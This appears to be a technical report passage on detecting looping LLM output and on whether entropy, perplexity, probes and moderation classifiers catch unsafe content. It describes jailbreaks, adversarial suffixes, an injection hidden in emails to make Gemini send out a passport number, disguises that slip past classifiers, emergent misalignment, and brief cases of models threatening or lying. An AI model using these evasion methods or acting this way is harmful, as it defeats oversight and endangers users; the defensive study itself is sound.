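A loop uses a server until it reaches the length limit, and it slows down other users' requests too. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, measured this while an open model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, transcribed three sets of scanned documents. The server handled up to 30 requests at once and cut each one off at 8,192 tokens. The researchers then calculated how long each set would have taken if the looping requests had lasted as long as the average healthy one. They also compared healthy requests that ran alongside a long loop with those that didn't:

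| Document set | Actual time | Time without loops | Time saved | Extra duration of healthy requests alongside a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 42% | 15% |

The loops added 3.1 minutes to a job that would have taken 4.2 minutes without them, an increase of 74%. A summary on daily.dev understates this increase, saying that fewer than 3% of requests inflated the run time by over 42%. In the paper, 42% is the share of the actual run time that removing the loops would save.

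The third set is an extreme case. All its healthy requests had finished almost three minutes before the end, and after that the server processed only loops. A busy service would have given the free slots to new requests, so its losses would probably be closer to those in the first two sets.

Healthy requests slow down because they share memory with the looping request. Each request's KV cache grows with its length, so a very long answer leaves room for fewer others. But the comparison is between different periods of the same job, and some of the difference could come from harder documents that happened to run during a loop.

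Suppose a normal transcription takes 1,000 tokens, a loop begins at token 500 and the alarm sounds at token 700. Stopping there and restarting takes 1,700 tokens if the second attempt works, compared with 8,192 for letting the loop run. Even if the alarm came at token 4,000, the total would be 5,000.

A false alarm in this example wastes at most about 1,000 tokens, while a correct alarm at token 700 saves about 6,500. The operator therefore saves computing time overall if more than about 13% of the alarms are correct.

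### Retrying and backtracking

A retry works well if the loop happened by chance, but some prompts cause loops nearly every time. One Gemma 4 model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the constellations. At that rate, three retries would have a 33% chance of producing at least one answer without a loop.

Prompts that have already caused a loop are also likely to be harder than average. Pipis and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of answers to the hardest third of AIME problems and 13% of answers to the easiest third. An operator who estimates the success of retries from the overall loop rate will therefore be too optimistic.

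Changing the sampling settings usually reduces looping. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines wrong answers to AIME 2025 problems and counts an answer as looping if the model keeps returning to a point in its reasoning that it has already found to be wrong. In a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 83% of wrong answers looped with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling. In a version with 14 billion parameters, the shares were 44% and 28%.

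A higher temperature can make numerical loops more common, though. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature of Phi-4-reasoning from 0.1 to 1.0 and loosened the cut-off, sentence loops on LoopBench fell from 33% to 9%, but numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%. For this model, the software would have to choose retry settings according to the type of loop.

Another option is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues tested a strong penalty of 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B by asking it for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax, because the penalty had suppressed the correct commands after their first use. The penalty also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 did not damage the code.

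Backtracking keeps the good part of an answer and regenerates only the end, but it is hard to know how far to go back. The internal detector triggered an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the first repeat, which suggests that the reasoning had often gone wrong long before the text began to repeat. If the software deletes only the repeated sentences, the model may remain stuck. The backtracking controller that Ettifouri and colleagues tested on GSM8K deleted only recent tokens, and its gains in accuracy were inconclusive.

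### Changing the cache or the model

*LoopGuard* removes the repeated part of a text from the model's KV cache but leaves the text itself unchanged. It checks the latest 256 tokens for three signs: a type-token ratio below 0.2, a compression ratio below 0.12, and a run of about six tokens for which the model's top prediction had a probability above 0.9. If at least two are present and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated part and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent tokens from outside the loop.

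The long window delays the first sign. A ratio below 0.2 means the window contains at most 51 different tokens. If the loop has 30 different tokens, the ratio doesn't fall that low until about 200 tokens after the first repeat begins. If the loop has 60, the ratio never falls below 0.2, and the program has to rely on the other two signs.

*LoopGuard* tested its method on two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using its own prompts designed to cause loops. The method cut the share of answers that looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%, and the average length from about 2,450 tokens to about 1,400. Most interventions came between tokens 800 and 1,300, early enough to save a large part of the 2,500-token limit. The model kept falling back into repetition, however, and a typical answer needed three to five interventions.

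These loop rates probably make the method look better than it is. An answer counted as a loop only if it ran to at least 2,480 tokens and fell below the same limits for type-token ratio and compression that *LoopGuard* uses. An answer that stopped early with half its content missing would have counted as a success. On a separate test of questions about long documents, the method scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the ordinary cache, so it did no visible harm there.

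The test also supports using several signs together. When the program relied only on high token probabilities, it intervened more often, because healthy text can also be highly predictable, and 35% of the answers still looped.

Lazaridis and colleagues changed the model's weights instead. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, they found one neuron whose activity made loops more likely, and reversed the sign of its output. On the prompts and random seeds they had used to choose the edit, loops fell from 13 of 128 answers to none.

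The edit was much less effective on new tests. It fixed five loops but caused three new ones, so loops fell only from 6 of 96 answers to 4. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. Larger edits worked better, reducing loops on the new tests from 46 of 384 answers to 12 across four Gemma 4 models. But when the researchers allowed longer answers, the two largest models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the same words.

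These edits are permanent, so they need no alarm and have no lead time, but they also affect every healthy answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest applying an edit only when a detector raises an alarm, but they leave that for future work.

On Qwen3.5-4B, they also compared their method with Liquid AI's training method, which teaches a model to avoid the tokens that start loops. Before training, one detector found loops in 181 of 400 answers. After training it found none, so counting only loops would have suggested that the problem was solved, but 113 of those 181 answers still ran to the length limit.

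### Handing over to another model or a person

A stronger model can sometimes continue where a weaker one gets stuck. In the case that Pipis and colleagues studied, the teacher model made progress when it continued from just before the student began looping. Even when both models sampled at a high temperature from that point, the teacher was far more likely to find the ideas needed to solve the problem.

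Source Library, a project that translates scanned texts with language models, has figures from many more cases. Its translations collapsed on 0.378% of Latin pages with an older cheap model, 0.208% with the current cheap model and 0.035% with a stronger one. If the project sent only the collapsed pages to the stronger model, that model would handle at most about four pages in a thousand. Those pages may be harder than average, so the stronger model would probably fail on more than 0.035% of them.

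A person needs far more lead time than a program. In the email example, 18 seconds is too short for someone to notice the alarm, read the draft and decide what to do. The software therefore has to stop the agent and save its state, so that the email isn't sent before the person has decided.

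## Whether these signals reveal unsafe content

An operator who already records entropy and repetition for every response might hope that the same numbers also reveal unsafe content, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unsafe output comes from an abnormal state of the model.
2. Abnormal states leave marks in simple statistics such as entropy.
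3. These statistics therefore reveal unsafe output.

Unsafe content sometimes accompanies a breakdown, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku sent threats in capitals in Vending-Bench. It can also appear without one, as in Grok's behavior in July 2025, which xAI blamed on bad instructions, and the calm sentence in which Claude Opus 5.5 lied about the price of soda.

Even if both premises were true, the marks would also have to be rare in safe output, or most alarms would be false.

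### Entropy of refusals and harmful answers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and measured the entropy of the output. They averaged it over all the tokens in each answer, then compared refusals with harmful answers:

| Model | Average entropy of refusals | Average entropy of harmful answers | KS statistic |
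| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.476 |

In refusals, entropy was low from the first tokens onward. In harmful answers it was higher and varied more. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which reinforces refusals until their wording is almost fully predictable. A jailbreak pushes the model into text it has been trained on less. If they are right, a jailbroken model is in an unusual state, and entropy reflects it.

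The signal is still too weak for an alarm on single answers. The KS statistic limits how well any threshold can separate harmful answers from refusals. An alarm that sounds on 1% of refusals can catch at most 58% of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 31% from Llama-3.2-3B, and the real rates could be much lower. Each model would also need its own threshold, because refusals from Qwen2.5-3B have almost as much entropy as harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

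A bigger problem is that most safe answers aren't refusals, so the comparison doesn't show that harmful answers have more entropy than ordinary helpful ones. When the researchers sorted tokens by function, tokens describing a risk had the lowest entropy and tokens expressing willingness to help had the highest. A model also expresses willingness to help when someone asks for a cake recipe, so high entropy may mean only that the model is answering the question.

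A breakdown alarm could even flag safe outputs and miss unsafe ones. For example, an alarm that triggers when entropy falls below 0.5, a limit meant to catch loops, would flag a typical refusal from Llama-3.1-8B but not a typical harmful answer.

Entropy is more useful for comparing several answers to the same harmful prompt. Shen and colleagues had each model write a group of answers, then trained it to favor those with the lowest entropy. In three of the models, the share of failed jailbreak attempts rose from 84–96% to about 99% or more. This could only work if the lower-entropy answers were usually refusals. A runtime alarm normally has only one answer to work with, so it can't make the same comparison.

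The first token of an answer has a similar weakness. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) notes that the most probable first tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", often appear whatever the user intends. Its method therefore uses less obvious tokens whose average probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Finding them requires labeled examples of both, so the method is closer to a trained harm detector than to a plain output statistic.

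### Entropy across the prompt

Some detectors check the prompt before the model answers. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an automated search adds to a request to make the model comply. Their detector uses the entropy of the model's next-token predictions as it reads the prompt:

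1. The program records the entropy at each token of the system prompt, and takes the median and a measure of the spread as its baseline.
2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the median from the entropy and divides by the spread.
3. A CUSUM with an allowance of zero adds up the results, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit.

Suppose the median is 2.0 nats, the spread is 0.5 and the limit is 12. Each token of a suffix with an entropy of 2.6 nats per token adds 1.2 to the sum, so the alarm sounds at the suffix's tenth token. A single harmless token at 5.0 nats adds 6, and each ordinary token at 1.9 nats after it subtracts 0.2.

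The researchers tested this on six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five automated attack methods, and 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, the perplexity of the whole prompt performed about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51. The highest perplexity in any short window did better, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.91, and the entropy detector reached 0.82 to 0.91.

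The published figures imply that, at the threshold with the best F1 score on LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy detector caught roughly 84% of the attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 260 would be correct. Ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, because half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set and the matching was designed to make them difficult.

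Most of the improvement came from adding up evidence over many tokens. Replacing entropy with each token's surprise, while keeping the CUSUM, raised the F1 score on LLaMA-2-7B from 0.82 to 0.87.

This detector responds to the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that malicious requests have much the same entropy as normal ones until the suffix begins, so a harmful request written in plain language without a suffix would be unlikely to set off the alarm.

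### Perplexity of injected text

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. Their test emails contained hidden instructions meant to make Gemini send out a user's passport number. Three automated methods wrote these instructions. One of them, Beam Search, produced unintelligible strings, while the other two wrote readable sentences.

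The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails:

| Method that wrote the hidden text | Readable? | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Search | No | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The exact rates are uncertain because the samples may have been small. For example, 68.75% equals 11 out of 16. In a further test, the researchers scored the text in windows of 20 tokens. The filter caught 81% of the attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% when they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%.

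The difference between readable and unreadable text is much larger than any such uncertainty, because perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and a well-written instruction to forward a document looks like any other sentence in an email. Gemini 1.5 is an old model, but a newer one would probably not assign higher perplexity to readable instructions.

Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Their harmless examples were all spam emails, so the 1% false-positive rate might not hold for a coding assistant. But the filter needs almost no extra computation, so keeping it as a check for garbled strings is reasonable, as long as nobody assumes an email is safe because it passed.

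### Entropy inside the model

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the probabilities used to sample the next token. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful prompts in the earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into a next-token distribution, as if the model had stopped there. They then computed the entropy of this distribution at each token of the prompt.

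The most successful measure tested was monotonicity, the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5.0, 4.6, 4.7, 4.1 and 3.8, three of the four steps count, so monotonicity is 0.75. The direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

The harmful prompts came from three standard collections: AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers compared them first with ordinary harmless prompts, then with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones:

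| Model | AUC against ordinary harmless prompts | AUC against harmless lookalikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The measure usually ranked harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones as more suspicious than the harmful prompts themselves. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They have not yet compared it with simpler explanations, such as the prompt's length or topic. They also set no threshold, so they report no false-positive rate, and they did not check whether the models would have given harmful answers.

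The Llama and Gemma models in this test were base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants or refuse requests. Their entropy patterns therefore can't come from a conflict with trained refusals, the explanation that Shen and colleagues give for jailbroken answers.

An output statistic would also be less informative. A related measure, the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, had an AUC of about 0.80 at the chosen middle layer of both Llama and Gemma. At the last layer, the AUC fell to 0.72 for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma.

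*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures attention entropy inside the model while it writes the answer. This entropy is low when the model concentrates on a few earlier tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. The program compares the entropy with its value at the end of the prompt, adds up the deviations over time and uses the result to adjust the model's computation.

Attention entropy at the best layers separated harmful prompts from school math problems with an AUC close to 1.0. This was an easy test, since a program that looked for numbers might have done nearly as well. Dang and colleagues write that harmless answers can also produce sustained deviations, so they treat the accumulated signal as a way to control the model, "not a label of harmfulness".

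Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest how common these deviations are. With the full method, the model refused 1.4% of harmless prompts about sensitive topics. Without the separate baseline for each prompt, it refused 78%, and without the accumulation over time, it refused 83%. These refusals came after the program intervened, so they don't directly measure an alarm's false-positive rate. But an operator who set a fixed limit on the raw signal could expect many false alarms.

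### Fluent answers from misaligned models

Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task and it begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it after training GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. The training clearly changed the model, so this is a good test of whether such a change can be detected in the model's text.

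Most studies use another model to score each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discards answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, then counts the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses similar cutoffs and explains that they prevent gibberish from counting as harmful.

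Every answer counted in a published misalignment rate has already passed a coherence test, so an alarm that caught only incoherent answers would miss all of them. Because the researchers removed incoherent answers before counting, these rates don't show whether misaligned models always write fluently. Finding out requires checking how many answers were coherent before that filtering.

In some models, nearly all harmful answers are coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in one set of measurements, every answer from every fine-tuned model was coherent. Its misaligned model's lowest coherence score across 2,100 answers was 70. Adding a particular pattern to an untouched model's activations also caused misalignment. As the strength of the pattern increased, more answers became misaligned while the text stayed fluent. Coherence collapsed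 only at a higher strength, so an alarm for incoherence would have sounded after the harmful answers had begun.

Other models do lose coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured the rise in eight kinds of bad behavior as

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

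so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over all the datasets:

| Model | Rise in bad behavior (Δ) | Change in the share of coherent answers, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
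| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

Coherence fell in every model, but Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning and a poor guide to misalignment. The table partly supports that view. Across all eight models, the correlation between the rise in bad behavior and the loss of coherence is 0.73, but much of this comes from the last two models, in which fine-tuning hardly changed behavior or coherence. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few models.

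Gemma-4-31B became more harmful with almost no loss of coherence. Its rate of deceptive answers rose by 42.5% of the gap between the old rate and 100%, while its share of coherent answers fell by less than one percentage point.

Coherence can also fall after harmless training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but innocent datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and music and one of factual answers that mention excrement. They then collected 1,200 answers from each model:

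| Training data | Incoherent answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers among the coherent ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpopular tastes | 282 | 918 | 54 (5.9%) |
| Excrement | 161 | 1,039 | 47 (4.5%) |

A perfect detector of incoherence would have flagged 282 answers from the first model and 161 from the second, and missed all 101 misaligned ones. The misalignment counts depend on which judge scores the answers and on whether scores exactly at the limits count. Across these choices, the misalignment rate for the same answers from the first model ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

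Real output statistics would probably do worse than this perfect detector. The judge's instructions describe an answer with a coherence score of 50 as somewhat confused or rambling, which is much milder than word salad, and a completely wrong answer can still score 100. An answer that scores 50 might not repeat itself or have unusual entropy.

Entropy may be an especially poor signal after harmful fine-tuning. If jailbroken answers have high entropy because the model was trained on little text like them, fine-tuning on harmful text should lower that entropy. The model could then write harmful answers with confidence, and Ettifouri and colleagues point out that a monitor centered on the model's own entropy can't react to a confident token.

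A fall in coherence after fine-tuning is still worth investigating, since it means the training has damaged the model's writing and may have changed its behavior too. But an operator needs to test a newly fine-tuned model for harmful answers even if its coherence, entropy and repetition rate have not changed.

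## Comparison with moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier judges whether a prompt or response is harmful by comparing its meaning with a written policy on what a service allows and forbids. An output statistic measures only how far the text's form departs from normal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) counts "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an attack and a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked as harmless. Both are short, fluent questions about hacking, and they don't differ in letter case, script or repetition in any way that would separate them.

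### How a classifier learns a policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests on every topic, along with harmful and harmless answers.
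3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents new jailbreaks.
4. The developers fine-tune language models on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer and updates its score after every token, and the server stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

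Developers can set the baseline for a repetition count using only normal output, but to train a moderation classifier they need labeled examples of harm, and new ones whenever the policy changes.

With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, so the model refused 3,800 more requests per million, most of them presumably harmless. They added 23.7% to the compute, about ten times the 2.4% that Mason and Anand reported for exporting entropy.

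Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty program that offered money for jailbreaks that got past an earlier version of the classifier. A server flaw let them keep receiving text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own. Output statistics have the same limitation with long strings of digits, because only the prompt shows whether the repetition is correct.

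Another attack had the model put a pair of brackets between every two letters. An output statistic might help here because the punctuation rate would be very high, but it would not help against the food flavorings attack.

The researchers then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so to run it less often they tried a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations at each token. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

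For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the exchange and the software combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the combined score is 0.65, so a strong probe score can outweigh a classifier score of the opposite sign.

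| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in compute comes from the probe. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passes about 10% of exchanges to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

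Cunningham and colleagues scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the production version. They contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the difference.

The evidence that the production version is the hardest to break is also weak. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

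### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models that classified the same prompts. Their overall error rate is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The long prompts in the table contain whole code repositories, and the disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

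| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% | 21% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13% | 34% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% | 42% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55% | 42% | 3.71% |
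| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% | 48% | 6.18% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44% | 0% | 4% | 21.93% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Gemini models and performs nearly as well as the best of them. The paper's text describes a variant as better than every language model tested, but in the paper's results that variant has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than that of either Flash or Pro.

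The two probes at the bottom fail on long prompts for opposite reasons. One averages the scores of all tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 899,950 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no attack. The other uses only the highest scores, so it detects those 50 tokens but also picks up the few odd tokens that score high in almost any harmless prompt of that length. The selected probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which mostly avoids both problems.

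Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a Gemini model, using two thresholds. The software accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. When about 8% of the prompts went to Gemini Flash, the error was lower than for either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

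All of these tests used prompts, so they don't establish how well the probes would work on answers.

### Judging unfinished text

A moderator that stops an answer midway has to score text that may not be harmful yet. Rerunning an ordinary classifier as the text grows works badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses. It flagged 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole and 37% when it read them piece by piece.

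Training on partial text raises the question of how to label it. If every prefix gets the label of the finished answer, as in Sharma and colleagues' classifier, an innocent opening such as "Here is how" counts as harmful whenever the rest is. The model then learns to give it a middling score. Three moderators label the text in different ways:

- SCM, the system built by Li and colleagues, learns from labels on single words. A language model marks the harmful sentences, and a program then labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful.
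- StreamGuard, from Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, learns to forecast. Four language models each write four continuations of a prefix, and a safety classifier scores all sixteen. The average is the label. If twelve score 1 and four score 0, the prefix gets 0.75, even if it contains nothing harmful yet.
- SentGuard, from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, learns from labels on prefixes that end at a sentence boundary, with more examples from around the point where the harm begins.

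| System | Judges after every | How early it stops harmful answers | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCM, 7B | Token | After 18% of the text on average | 97% | 2.3% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | Token | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases | 95% | 4.5% |
| SentGuard, 4B | Sentence | Within two sentences in 90.5% of cases | 97% within six sentences | 7.4% |

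The test sets differ, so the table doesn't show which system is best. For instance, the safe answers in StreamGuard's test set were chosen because they share many words with harmful ones.

SCM stops an answer once it has classified k tokens as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91. Unlike a CUSUM, the count never goes down, so a long harmless answer is more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one. If SCM misclassifies one harmless token in 500, a harmless answer of 5,000 tokens will contain 10 false positives on average, enough to stop it at k = 10.

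A detection that StreamGuard counts as "on time" can still come too late for a user who watches the text appear, because the harmful sentence may already be on the screen. SentGuard avoids this by checking each sentence before showing it. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the average answer in the test, which had 16 short chunks of text. SentGuard instead checks one chunk while the model writes the next, which adds only 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

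On harmful answers, SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the test set, and saved about 200 tokens per answer on average. The moderator uses more compute than this saves. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, stopping it early saves an average of 0.2 tokens across all answers, while the 4-billion-parameter moderator has to check every sentence of all 1,000. The main benefit is that users see less of the harmful text. By contrast, a loop alarm needs almost no compute, and each correct alarm can save thousands of tokens.

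### Statistics and classifiers on the same prompts

The most direct comparison comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, who ran several kinds of detector on the same five sets of prompts. Their own method is partway between an output statistic and a trained classifier. It computes how likely the model is to open its answer with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and how likely it is to open with agreement, such as "Of course". The score is

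s = ℓ_refusal − ℓ_agreement

where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token of those openings. If the refusals average −0.5 and the agreements −2.0, s is 1.5, and the prompt is probably harmful. The extra computation takes 3 to 15 milliseconds because the server can reuse its KV cache.

Four of the detectors in the table depend on the guarded model, so their scores are ranges over eight models:

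| Detector | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 23–37% |
| Confidence in the first token of the answer | 66–77% |
| Small classifier on hidden states (HSF) | 73–76% |
| Prefix Probing | 79–86% |
| Prompt Guard 2, up to 86 million parameters | 22–23% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 79% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) and Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 86% |

Perplexity did very badly, as it had with readable injections in emails. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it because Yang and colleagues fixed its threshold at 50 for every model. But a better threshold could also overstate its performance, since flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 67% if half the prompts are harmful. First-token confidence is therefore less impressive than its score suggests, and an AUC would have been more informative.

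Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier, did no better than perplexity. It mainly detects attempts to trick a model, so it misses harmful requests in plain language. Training a classifier helps only if the policy it learns matches the harm the operator wants to catch.

Prefix Probing also depends on labeled examples, because it uses a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts to search for the best openings. Its AUC on Qwen3-8B was 0.30, worse than guessing, with openings written by hand and 0.84 with those found by the search.

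The advantage of trained classifiers shrinks when someone disguises the prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. Each detector was set to flag as many harmless prompts as the guarded model refused, typically 4.5%. At that rate, a classifier based on word counts caught 24% of the harmful prompts, the probability that the answer would open with a refusal caught 31%, a linear probe caught 32%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. The guarded models themselves refused 32%. On prompts similar to the training data, the probes and Llama Guard 3 had been almost perfect.

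A method called Latent Guard caught 44% using the model's activations from just before the answer began. But its score mostly tracked whether the model would refuse, so it would be of little use against a jailbreak that fully overcomes refusal.

Both comparisons cover only prompts. No published test seems to compare entropy, repetition, letter case and script with a moderation classifier on the same generated answers and at the same false-positive rate. Such a test should include broken answers as well as harmful ones, because broken answers are the failures that output statistics detect best.

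### Whether a harm classifier notices a loop

A harm classifier is unlikely to flag a loop. A list that repeats "Volans" forty times breaks no rule about weapons or threats, so "harmless" is the correct label. The classifier's response to word salad is harder to predict. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block coded messages, and a similar classifier might mistake some gibberish for a coded message.

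*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) adds separate checks for broken text when measuring whether jailbreaks worked. A program flags an answer if a sentence of at least ten characters appears three times or any run of five words appears four times. It also flags text in which one token makes up over 25% of the total or common function words make up less than 8%. A small trained classifier checks for other gibberish. WildGuard, the harm classifier, scores only the borderline answers that remain.

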